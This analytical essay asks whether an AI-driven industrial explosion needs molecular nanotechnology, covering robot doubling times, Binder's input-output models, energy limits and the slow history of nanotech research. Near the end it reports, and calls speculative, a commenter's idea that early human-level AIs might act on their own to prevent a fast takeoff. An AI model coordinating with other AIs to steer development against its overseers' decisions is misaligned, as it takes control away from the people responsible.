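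Davidson and Hadshar treat 2.1 years as the doubling time. It should be somewhat shorter, because new equipment would start producing more equipment before the 2.1 years were up. With continuous compounding, and ignoring wear, the doubling time is 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. But labour accounts for roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and if running the robots cost as much as that labour, the doubling time would rise to 2.9 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from robots working day and night to outweigh this, and think that better management by AI could make production two to four times faster. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

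They also made an estimate from the price of a robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But $100,000 is the price of a robot from an existing factory. Doubling the number of robots means building new factories quickly, which costs more and brings the estimate back up to about a year. They put less weight on this method.

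The note gives a doubling time of around a year in the main text, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The difference matters because doubling every three years means growing 26% a year, which is slightly too slow to meet the definition of explosive growth.

### Why they expect doubling times to shrink

Most products get cheaper as people make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots will double between one and five times before their rate of growth doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year, then after about six years the robots would be doubling every six days, and 100,000 robots would have become 26 billion.

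Such a curve is unreliable that far beyond the data. Under the note's most optimistic assumption, the same method eventually gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is absurd for anything made in a factory.

For a more realistic limit, they looked at animals. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in days and a population of rats in about six weeks. Both species have brains and can move and handle things, so complicated machines can evidently copy themselves that fast. But molecular machinery builds a rat from food that already contains most of the molecules the rat needs, while a robot factory has to start with ore. The animals are therefore better evidence for what some form of nanotechnology could achieve than for what conventional factories could.

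In the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader proposed another route: growing large amounts of biomass as small, fast-breeding creatures, then using something like metamorphosis to turn it into large working animals that would build factories. The reader thought this would be easier to develop than proper nanotechnology. It wouldn't need an assembler, but nobody knows how to do it.

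### How fast an economy can copy itself

Manufacturing can't grow alone for long, because the mines, power stations and roads it depends on have to grow too. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for all of these using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other.

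An economy with only two industries shows how the method works. Suppose that machines do all the work and last for ever.

| Industry | Used up per $1 of output | Equipment needed per $1 of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | $0.20 of electricity | $1 of machines |
| Electricity | Nothing (sunlight is free) | $4 of machines |

This economy needs $20 of electricity to make $100 of machinery a year. That takes $180 of machines, with $100 in the machinery industry and $80 in the power industry. All $100 of new machinery can go into expansion, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of 100/180, or 0.56 a year, and doubles in 1.25 years.

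The machinery industry alone would suggest a doubling time of about eight months. The power stations account for the rest of the doubling time. If the power stations needed twice as many machines for the same output, the total stock would be $260 and the doubling time would be 1.8 years.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries, using tables from 2017. In general form it is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

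where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses up, *D* the equipment that wears out, *B* the equipment that each industry needs for a given output, and *g* the growth rate. The solution gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together when they reinvest everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s.

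The first row of the next table assumes that labour is free. Each later row adds a complication to the rows above it. All the figures assume factories run around the clock except for realistic maintenance pauses.

| Added assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace labour, at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
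| New equipment and buildings take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates compound continuously, so 0.59 means growth of 80% a year and 0.32 means 38%. Even the rate in the last row counts as explosive. If factories kept their present hours, that rate would be 0.23, or 26% a year, a little below the threshold for explosive growth.

The cost of robots makes little difference to the doubling time. Binder assumes that a robot's body costs $30,000, and calculates that it would pay for itself in about six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time at present factory hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1, before allowing for delays or consumption. The results are similar in other rich countries. With free labour, 16 rich countries with usable data, including the US, have doubling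 times between 1.0 and 1.8 years.

Hanson's estimate of weeks or months for factories could still be right. By Binder's figures, the machine-tool industry could produce in about a month all the machine tools it needs to reproduce itself, but it couldn't also produce the steel, buildings and electricity.

### Starting from today's economy

In an economy growing at its maximum rate, machinery would be 17% of output, compared with 1.1% now, and construction would be almost 20%. The United States could not start growing at that rate immediately because it has far too many shops and offices and far too few machine tools.

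In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change, either holding consumption at its present level or letting it rise. He uses energy as a measure of the economy's size, because everything needs it and the energy industry is slow to expand. If half of output goes into investment and new capacity takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

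Growth would be about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. By this measure, explosive growth would begin more than four years after robots became able to do all the work. That delay is long compared with the doubling times in the table, but short compared with most estimates of how long MNT would take at the current rate of research.

Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses would save only a few months, because people need much of what those assets produce and houses can't be used to make machine tools. Starting with a small investment delays growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 0.1% of GDP into a self-copying robot sector, and the economy doubles in about twelve years.

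Binder assumes throughout that capable AI and robots already exist. In a comment posted as djbinder, he says the research needed to create them "has been done" by the time his calculation begins. His results therefore give the time from full automation to explosive growth, but don't predict when full automation will come.

### Faster methods and the energy bottleneck

Otherwise, these calculations hold technology constant, which is unrealistic for an economy full of AI. Binder then asked how much faster such an economy could grow by using methods that engineers already know but don't use because labour is expensive.

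A fully automated company could do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. It could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, a machine designed to last 30 years would make little sense, because it would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of its working life. If robots were cheap, the company could also revive old methods. A steel mill in 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel.

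With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, if all output is reinvested. The savings on offices are the most certain part of this estimate. Nobody knows how far companies could cut the cost of their equipment by making it less durable. The estimate also assumes that AI eliminates the time companies spend waiting for permits, which is more a political forecast than an engineering one.

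At these speeds, energy becomes the tightest constraint. A power station can't contribute to growth until it has produced as much energy as went into building it. Burning more coal and gas would allow fast growth at first but would severely damage the climate. If the automated economy ran entirely on electricity from today's solar farms, its maximum growth rate would fall from 1.15 a year to 0.48, and its doubling time would rise from seven months to 17.

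Manufacturers design solar panels to last about 25 years, and most of the material in a panel protects it from the weather. Binder considers a panel that would last only one year, a thin plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Including overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Accounting for the factories and construction time raises the shortest possible doubling time to 16 days.

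This limit applies only to energy production. The rest of the economy would probably grow more slowly, because robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains than plastic film. Some components are also unproven. Researchers have tested one battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder used Claude to help size the equipment, and he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

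Even so, his result matters for the claim that explosive change depends on molecular nanotechnology, because he deliberately left atomically precise manufacturing out of the design. If he is roughly right, the energy needed to make solar panels doesn't rule out doubling times of a few weeks, and achieving those times wouldn't require atomically precise manufacturing.

### Will AI be able to do the work?

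Many economists expect far less growth from AI. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. He calculated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will take over (roughly 5%) by the average cost saving on each (about 14%), which gives a productivity gain of 0.7%. Extra investment accounts for the rest of the increase in GDP.

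Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for a decade. That is a fair criticism, given what AI can do now. But Acemoglu and Binder are mostly answering different questions, so both could be right. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI that does a small fraction of the work, and Binder estimated the effect of AI that does all of it.

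Robots are the weakest part of Binder's case. They still can't match human hands, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been made so far. Binder replies that control has held robots back more than hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. Some amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook. AI that controlled a robot as well as a person controls a hook could therefore do a lot of physical work.

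The examples show that much skilled work doesn't require anything as good as a human hand, but not that a robot could do the work quickly enough or run for months without breaking down. Surgeons accept expensive equipment because each operation is worth thousands of dollars, but a robot that sorts scrap metal has to be cheap and reliable.

Explosive growth had not begun by late 2026. No large economy was growing anywhere near 30% a year, and US growth was still in single digits. This is evidence against the view that AI would transform the economy as soon as it could write software and prove theorems. It is little evidence for or against Binder's forecast, because robots don't yet do most physical work.

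In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy points out that several transformative technologies have arrived since the first industrial revolution without causing explosive growth. He accepts that some Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year, and thinks this is a good reason to give explosive growth some chance. Electricity and computers made workers more productive but still needed them, so they are an imperfect guide to a technology that replaces workers.

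Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, points out that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but tells us very little about how likely it is. Showing that it is possible is enough to weaken the dependence claim, which holds that such growth is impossible without MNT.

### Obstacles after automation

Some tasks may resist automation even if most don't. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone displaced from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that most people could learn the remaining task and would want to do it. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over four years.

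Another objection, from growth theory, is that models of explosive growth often assume that doubling all the machines, including the AI, doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls this a "knife edge" assumption. Suppose output is proportional to *K*^α, where *K* is the amount of capital. Growth can continue at the same rate forever if α is exactly 1, but it eventually slows if α is even slightly smaller.

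Diminishing returns can take a long time to slow growth, though. Capital grows at a rate proportional to *K*^(α−1). If α is 0.95, the growth rate after a thousandfold expansion is still 71% of its starting value. If α is 0.8, it falls to a quarter. The objection is decisive against growth that never ends, but much weaker against a thousandfold expansion, which takes only about ten doublings.

Limited raw materials are one reason returns might diminish. Oil is the clearest case, because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building five times today's capital stock with present methods would take more than remains. Binder proposes electrifying instead. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 18, before allowing for construction delays and consumption. One reader of *The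 AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. If so, growth would be slower still, unless storage became much cheaper.

Metals are less of a problem. Binder estimates that for an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment as now, because the ore would be poorer. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and mining is only about 1% of output.

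Construction delays reduce growth more when everything else is fast. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If buildings tied up resources for an average of two years before they became useful, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, a doubling time of about 17 months. Chip factories are among the slowest to build, and a commenter on Binder's series, also titled *AI Industrial Takeoff*, noted that many people expect chips to be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long delays by building more chip factories. But if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, he thinks growth could be much slower until the cost came down.

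Governments might also ban robot factories. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview, Binder argues that such bans are unstable because a country that imposes one would fall behind competitors that don't. If an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. This is a strong argument that a ban would be hard to maintain everywhere for decades, but it is less convincing about the first few years, when the profits are still uncertain and the people losing their jobs can vote.

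Economists usually define explosive growth in terms of world output measured in money, whereas Binder counts physical production. If robots made cars almost free, cars would contribute less and less to GDP, however many the robots made. Services that people want from other people, such as babysitting or live singing, would make up more of the total. GDP could then grow much more slowly than the number of machines. Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP, so someone who defines explosive growth as 30% GDP growth can accept his whole calculation and still doubt that GDP will grow that fast.

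### What molecular nanotechnology would add

Estimated doubling times without MNT range from a few weeks to a couple of years, and the shortest are the least certain. Drexler's figure of 10,000 seconds, about 2.8 hours, is far shorter than any of them.

| System | Estimated doubling time | Needs MNT? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods with robots, some output consumed | 26 months | No |
| Today's methods with robots, all output reinvested | 14 months | No |
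| Reoptimised methods, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months | No |
| Thin-film solar power, energy limit only | 16 days | No |
| Nanofactory in *Nanosystems* | Under 2.8 hours | Yes |

Much of the difference comes from size. Freitas and Merkle expect copying time to shrink in proportion to a machine's length, following the scaling rule behind Drexler's design. A metre-wide system that copies itself in a year would therefore have to shrink to a third of a millimetre to do it in 10,000 seconds. If the larger system's parts had to fit together to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the smaller system's parts would have to fit to within about three nanometres, the length of some 20 carbon–carbon bonds. No existing factory can make complete machines that precisely, so the fastest doubling times probably do require MNT or something close to it.

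But machines could get much smaller before that point. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman describes a metal shed about a metre across, weighing 50 kilograms and full of robot arms and machine tools. It would be made of ordinary metal parts and would make more sheds like itself. He calculated that if everything were about five times smaller than in an ordinary workshop, the number of sheds would double in about five weeks. Feynman calls his analysis crude, and he found that some things, including ovens and electric motors, don't speed up as they shrink.

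Energy also limits how much MNT could add. By Binder's figures, even the thin solar film takes about 28 hours to collect the energy used to make it, ignoring cables, storage and factories. If making it took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, this would still take almost nine hours, three times the 2.8-hour doubling time in *Nanosystems*. Nanofactories might make a thinner film, or run for a while on fuel or existing power stations. But an economy that depended on sunlight couldn't keep doubling every 2.8 hours unless its collectors were several times thinner than Binder's. He thinks nanotechnology that had to store power and send it over long distances would still take weeks to double, and that doing everything locally might cut this to days.

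Some technologies, such as Kurzweil's cell-repairing nanorobots, would have to wait for MNT however fast the economy grew. But the lack of MNT might not limit the size of the economy for long. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of power. About nine doublings would bring that to 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the ceiling Davidson and Hadshar use to estimate how many robots the planet could support. Nine doublings would take nine years at one a year, or about 20 years at one every 26 months. So if robots could do all the work and nothing else stopped growth, having nanofactories from the start would bring the economy to that ceiling perhaps one or two decades sooner.

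## Why nanotechnology was slow, and whether AI removes the causes

Nanofactories could save a robot economy a decade or two only if AI developed them much faster than people have. How likely that is depends partly on why people have been so slow. Richard Jones's *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines around the turn of 2026, discusses the causes and asks whether the lack of progress in molecular nanotechnology postpones the Singularity.

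Jones considers three explanations. Many of MNT's proponents blame a conservative scientific establishment, which they think feared disruption and steered money towards conventional materials science. Another explanation is that Drexler and his followers worked mostly on theory and underestimated how hard the laboratory work would be. The third, which continues the criticism Jones has made since 2004, is that Drexler took his designs from mechanical engineering. Cells prove that sophisticated molecular machines are possible, but they work on quite different principles from gears and conveyor belts.

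Jones would find it plausible that AI could develop MNT quickly if politics were the only cause of the slow progress. But if Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology, "it's not clear that AI will help". Jones doesn't say whether AI would help if the causes were practical, although that is where it has the most obvious chance of helping.

### Where the money went

The proponents are right that very little public money went to MNT. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the United States has put nearly $47 billion into its nanotechnology programme since 2001, including the 2026 request. But the programme defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, which includes many powders, coatings and computer chips.

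| Agency | 2024, actual | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $765 million | $459 million |
| Department of Energy | $470 million | $368 million |
| National Science Foundation | $453 million | $131 million |
| Department of War | $374 million | $394 million |
| All others | $186 million | $97 million |
| Total | $2,248 million | $1,449 million |

"Materials science" is only a rough description of this spending, since medical research is the largest item. But the council's sample of small-business projects from 2023 shows what the proponents mean. It includes anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets, greenhouse glass containing quantum dots, and paper water filters with silver particles. No project in the sample aims to build anything by positioning molecules.

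Politics did play a part. A US nanotechnology bill of 2003 originally called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but Congress changed the study's subject to "molecular self-assembly". According to the Foresight Institute, Mark Modzelewski, spokesman for an industry group called the NanoBusiness Alliance, explained the change to a reporter by saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The National Research Council's committee considered Drexler's proposed factory anyway and recommended funding experiments.

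Research funding was slow to arrive. Zyvex Labs' *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2017) describes a Department of Energy call for proposals from December 2016, thirty years after *Engines of Creation*, as the first in which a US agency explicitly offered research funds for the subject. According to InterNano, a nanomanufacturing website, though, the department had already invited small businesses to apply for grants in the area for several years. Drexler was hardly an outcast by 2015, when he gave the keynote at one of the department's workshops.

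Funding stayed small. The Department of Energy (2018) announced up to $35 million for 24 projects across advanced manufacturing. Even if all of that money had gone to MNT, it would have been less than 0.1% of the $47 billion. Zyvex Labs' *$2.4 Million Grant Gives Big Boost to Atomic-Level Manufacturing Project* describes one award for atomically precise manufacturing, which funded work on faster STM methods at the University of Texas at Dallas.

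Jones has two replies. The first is that science is decentralised, and a young researcher can make a career by proving a Nobel laureate wrong. The second is that the quarrels of the early 2000s were American, and the United States didn't dominate nanotechnology then and is even less dominant now. He asks why China hasn't developed MNT if it is easy.

This is a good answer to the claim that MNT was nearly ready and the establishment suppressed it. It is a weaker answer to the more modest complaint that MNT needs hundreds of millions of dollars over many years before it yields anything useful. Researchers need equipment and salaries to prove a laureate wrong, and governments tend to copy one another's research priorities. One per cent of the American programme would have been $470 million, more than twice the budget of the Canadian project behind the silicon results.

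Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) may have been slow to develop even without anyone blocking it. One long-time follower of MNT argues that Drexler's thirty-year estimate assumed a government capable of another Manhattan Project or Apollo programme, and that the United States lost this ability around 1970. Private investors were unlikely to fund the research instead, because it might take ten to twenty years and the pioneers might not keep the profits. People would use the first assemblers partly to make better ones, so an early lead might not last, much as early work on operating systems gave IBM and Bell Labs little advantage over Microsoft and Apple.

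Another commenter compares MNT with the space colonies that the physicist Gerard O'Neill, one of Drexler's mentors, planned in the 1970s. Engineers did the calculations for the colonies and physics presumably allows them, but nobody built one.

A technology can be possible and still not get developed because it has no customer. AI would help if it made the project short and cheap enough for an investor to see a return. Supporters of nanotechnology wouldn't then have to win their old argument with the establishment, but somebody would still have to decide to fund the work.

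### What eighteen years of work shows

CBN Nano Technologies is a partial test, because it had a patient owner and, later, a government contribution. Its history goes back to 2008, and eighteen years later its researchers could move two carbon atoms at a time. The 2019 plan was to achieve commercial-scale atomically precise manufacturing within five years.

So money and willing experts were not enough to make MNT progress quickly, which supports the practical explanation. But "eighteen years" overstates the effort, because the company announced its large budget only in 2019 and outsiders don't know how many people worked on the problem before then. The first published experiment came about six years after the announcement.

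Eighteen years is not unusual, either. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer if one step is especially hard. CBN's pace makes Drexler's dates look naive, but it doesn't suggest that anything is deeply wrong with the chemistry.

Moving from a demonstration to manufacturing can take as long as reaching the demonstration did. Atomscale's *Charting the Path from Atom to Scale* gives the example of the insulating layer in Intel's transistors. By the 2000s, the old silicon dioxide layer was only a few atoms thick and leaked current. Intel knew years in advance what sort of replacement it needed, but making a hafnium-based material manufacturable took more than a decade, partly because other materials in the transistor had to change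 too.

Atomscale is a start-up that wants to use AI on this kind of problem, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, the Intel case is a reason for caution, because one of the richest manufacturers in the world needed over ten years for one layer of one component, and every part of a nanofactory would be new.

AI can take over some of the practical work. Adrien (2026), in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, reports that the AI system at Oak Ridge spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one by one to make a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance. Moving whole molecules is easier than breaking and making strong bonds, but both tasks benefit from a system that can work for long periods. If each attempt took ten minutes, which is a guess, a system that could work unattended would repeat all 351 of CBN's published carbon transfers in about 58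 hours.

This wouldn't cut eighteen years to three days, because most of those years presumably went into finding a tool, a surface and a procedure that worked. AI would have to shorten that search, and the Oak Ridge experiment is no evidence that it can.

### Cold silicon and warm cells

If the design is wrong, better laboratory work may only show that sooner. Jones's conceptual objection is based on the physics of warm, wet cells, but CBN did its experiments in a vacuum, most of them at 4 kelvin. At that temperature, thermal motion moves a part only about 12% as far as it would at room temperature.

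The experiments therefore don't address the objection where it is strongest, against Kurzweil's nanorobots in warm blood. They also don't test small machines of any kind, because an ordinary laboratory instrument moved the molecular tool, and that instrument is far too large for Brownian motion to matter.

On the other hand, biology is weak evidence about what a sealed factory could do. Evolution never had a dry vacuum to work in, and every step had to help something survive. Steelmaking is possible even though cells don't do it. The main regret in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, which summarizes this disagreement from the proponents' side, is that so little work since 2008 has tried to settle it.

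Calculation can settle part of the problem. Brownian motion can push a small ratchet backwards, and to counter this, one participant in an online argument about molecular nanotechnology proposed driving each step with about 20 times the typical thermal energy. The chance of a reversal at each step would then be roughly e⁻²⁰, or one in 485 million, so a device performing a million operations a second would slip about every eight minutes.

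The remedy is to drive each operation with more energy. The chance of a slip falls exponentially as the driving energy rises. Suppose a factory makes a kilogram of carbon products, with one operation for each of the 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If it drives each operation with 60 times the thermal energy, it would average less than one slip per kilogram and use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of driving energy. Slips caused by heat therefore increase the energy the factory needs, but they don't rule out the design.

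Other effects are harder to avoid. A physicist in the same argument, who had used a scanning tunneling microscope for his doctorate, said that most irregular clusters of atoms have several nearly stable arrangements, and that the energy released by any interesting reaction can shift them from one arrangement to another even at low temperatures. He compared a machine built this way to a robot made of jelly trying to shuffle cards without sensors.

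His opponent replied by imagining an ironworker in the distant past who knows from experience that iron comes out lumpy and full of grit, and so concludes that nobody will ever make a gear. Both comparisons fit the evidence so far. A hard engineering problem and a dead end look much the same to researchers for a long time, so slow progress isn't evidence for Jones's practical explanation over his conceptual one.

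Jones also points to approaches that did advance, such as molecular motors, for which Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and DNA nanotechnology, which Ned Seeman founded. Both drew on biology and reached the laboratory well before mechanosynthesis of carbon did. But chemists everywhere can work with DNA in a test tube, and very few people have tried mechanosynthesis, so the earlier progress may be due as much to convenience as to better principles. The carbon transfers of 2026 have also narrowed the gap.

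### Whether a wrong design would stop an AI

Even if Jones is right about the design, AI might still help, because a better designer can abandon a bad plan. Human engineers are already doing so. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) describes a two-day workshop in San Francisco whose first proposal was a molecular printer. One version would position ready-made molecular blocks, and another would activate chosen reaction sites across a surface.

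*Engineering Wet Programmable Nanosystems* (2026) departs further from Drexler's plan. It accepts that experiments have shown mechanosynthesis in principle, but looks for chemical methods that avoid ultra-high vacuum and could still capture "a meaningful fraction" of what Drexler described. Advances in protein design since 2020 also support this approach. If the delay came from drawing the wrong lessons from biology, AI has so far been most useful to researchers who avoided that mistake.

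Kokotajlo guessed that a million superintelligences would be ten times as likely to succeed in building a nanofactory if it didn't have to be made of diamond-like material.

Soft machines may not be a comparable substitute, because they can make only a limited range of things. They do copy themselves quickly. A bacterium can divide in under an hour, compared with the 10,000 seconds in *Nanosystems*. But Jones notes that DNA nanotechnology works only with a restricted range of materials, and cells grow wood and bone but not solar panels or computer chips. An AI that took his advice might produce chemicals, medicines and perhaps building materials extremely fast, and still need ordinary factories for other products.

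Jones's inference therefore holds for Drexler's machines but not for everything people wanted from them. It would hold for both if physics ruled out any design that combined the strength of diamond with the growth of bacteria. His essay doesn't argue that physics does, and he has long accepted that Drexler's approach breaks no physical law.

### The comparison with disbelief in AI

One forum commenter, who believes strongly that nanotechnology is possible, complains that people treat this belief as a sign of madness. The commenter thinks they are repeating, for the same reasons, the mistakes that they or others like them made about AI five years earlier, and suspects that disbelief in nanotechnology helps sustain the expectation of a "slow takeoff".

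Under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and growth would then speed up further. As one commenter replied, this is much faster growth than most people who call nanotechnology impossible expect.

Explosive growth doesn't need nanotechnology to start. In Binder's model, a robot economy comes close to a four-year doubling without it, and then speeds up. Drexler likewise told readers at the head of AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that they could ignore nanotechnology for most practical purposes, and called the article "a heads-up, not a key argument". Someone who stopped doubting molecular nanotechnology would have a reason to expect faster growth late in the process, but not much reason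 to change their mind about the start.

Critics usually reply to the comparison by pointing to MNT's record. In 1995 Drexler and six other futurists made predictions for the next thirty years, and one critic cites an evaluation that ranked him last. He had expected full assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen bodies by about now. The critic asks why anyone should listen to him today. Drexler's defenders answer that in 1986 he correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else did, and that he has mostly stopped giving dates.

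Missed forecasts are poor evidence that a technology is impossible, as the history of AI shows. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Decades of disappointment followed, but the sceptics who expected this to continue turned out to be wrong.

AI is a selective example because people remember it for having succeeded. O'Neill's colonies also have a long record of disappointment, and they remain unbuilt. It would be better to compare MNT now with AI before its breakthrough. AI researchers could already sell recommendation systems and speech recognition, and their programs improved fairly steadily as computers got faster. MNT has no intermediate products to sell and no measure of progress that has improved for years. The experiments on silicon may provide such a measure if the number of correctly placed atoms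 begins to rise.

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* treats nanotechnology as a warning for AI. In its account, the assembler was attractive because it promised to build anything cleanly and on command, but the nanoscale turned out to be wet and messy. This is a fair account of the hype, but it has aged badly as a forecast for AI, because AI systems already do much of what their promoters promised.

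### What AI companies expect of the physical world

According to Jones's review of 2025 on Soft Machines, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written hopefully of humanoid robots, run by human-level AI, that build factories to make more robots. Jones wonders whether Altman misunderstands the material base of industry, got carried away with a metaphor, or doesn't care whether his claim is true. Jones's alternative is AI that improves processes in increasingly automated factories, which he thinks China is pursuing aggressively. He doesn't say which picture will prove closer to reality.

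So Jones doubts both ways a superintelligence might act on the physical world. He doubts the robot route because manufacturing is hard. Altman's picture is close to the one that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder have since tried to quantify.

The supply of chips is a physical limit that AI companies already face. Jones notes that computer power grew more than a thousandfold between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, mainly because components shrank. Now demand grows exponentially, while supply grows closer to linearly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years because AI systems would bid up the price.

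A tenfold rise in price directly affects the speed-up claim, because the same budget buys a tenth as many artificial researchers. MNT would have to compete for them with every other use of AI, and a project that might pay off in ten years could be outbid by one that pays off next month.

### Choosing not to build it

People might also delay MNT on purpose, and fear may have slowed it already. *Engines of Creation* warned that self-copying machines could destroy life on Earth, and one commenter suspects this warning made its followers timid about asking for support. But Freitas, Merkle and the Foresight Institute asked repeatedly, so timidity can't explain much. The fear probably did more damage among other scientists. In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley complained that such stories had frightened children, and officials with a nanotechnology budget to defend had strong reason to avoid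 being associated with MNT.

*Drexler's Nanotech Software* (December 2024) gives a more recent example, a first-person account of considering whether to spend spare time on MSEP, Drexler's design program. The writer had the skills to contribute but leaned towards staying out. Attracting investors would require outlining a path to commercial nanotechnology by the early 2030s, and the writer worried that this might bring the technology sooner than people could handle. One person staying out makes little difference, but a few dozen would in a field this small.

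AI gives governments another reason to hold back nanotechnology. Nanofactories could make enormous numbers of computers, so a commenter in the forum discussion compares holding back nanotechnology with holding back chip factories. If superintelligence needs much more computing than exists now, and people can't yet control it, either measure would give them more time to learn how. The commenter adds that the first human-level AIs might also see the danger and try to prevent a takeoff that is too fast for them, in which case AI itself would become a cause of delay.

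This is speculative, and it depends on those AIs being able to coordinate and wanting what the commenter expects them to want. For now, restraint would be easier with MNT than with AI, because so few laboratories can do the work and nobody makes money from it. Restraint would get harder as AI systems learned to run microscopes and design molecules, and even if scanning probes were limited, thousands of biology laboratories could still pursue the protein route.

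Profits would make slowing down even harder. Clark reports that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. They presumably turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone, and a company with a working nanofactory wouldn't want to either.
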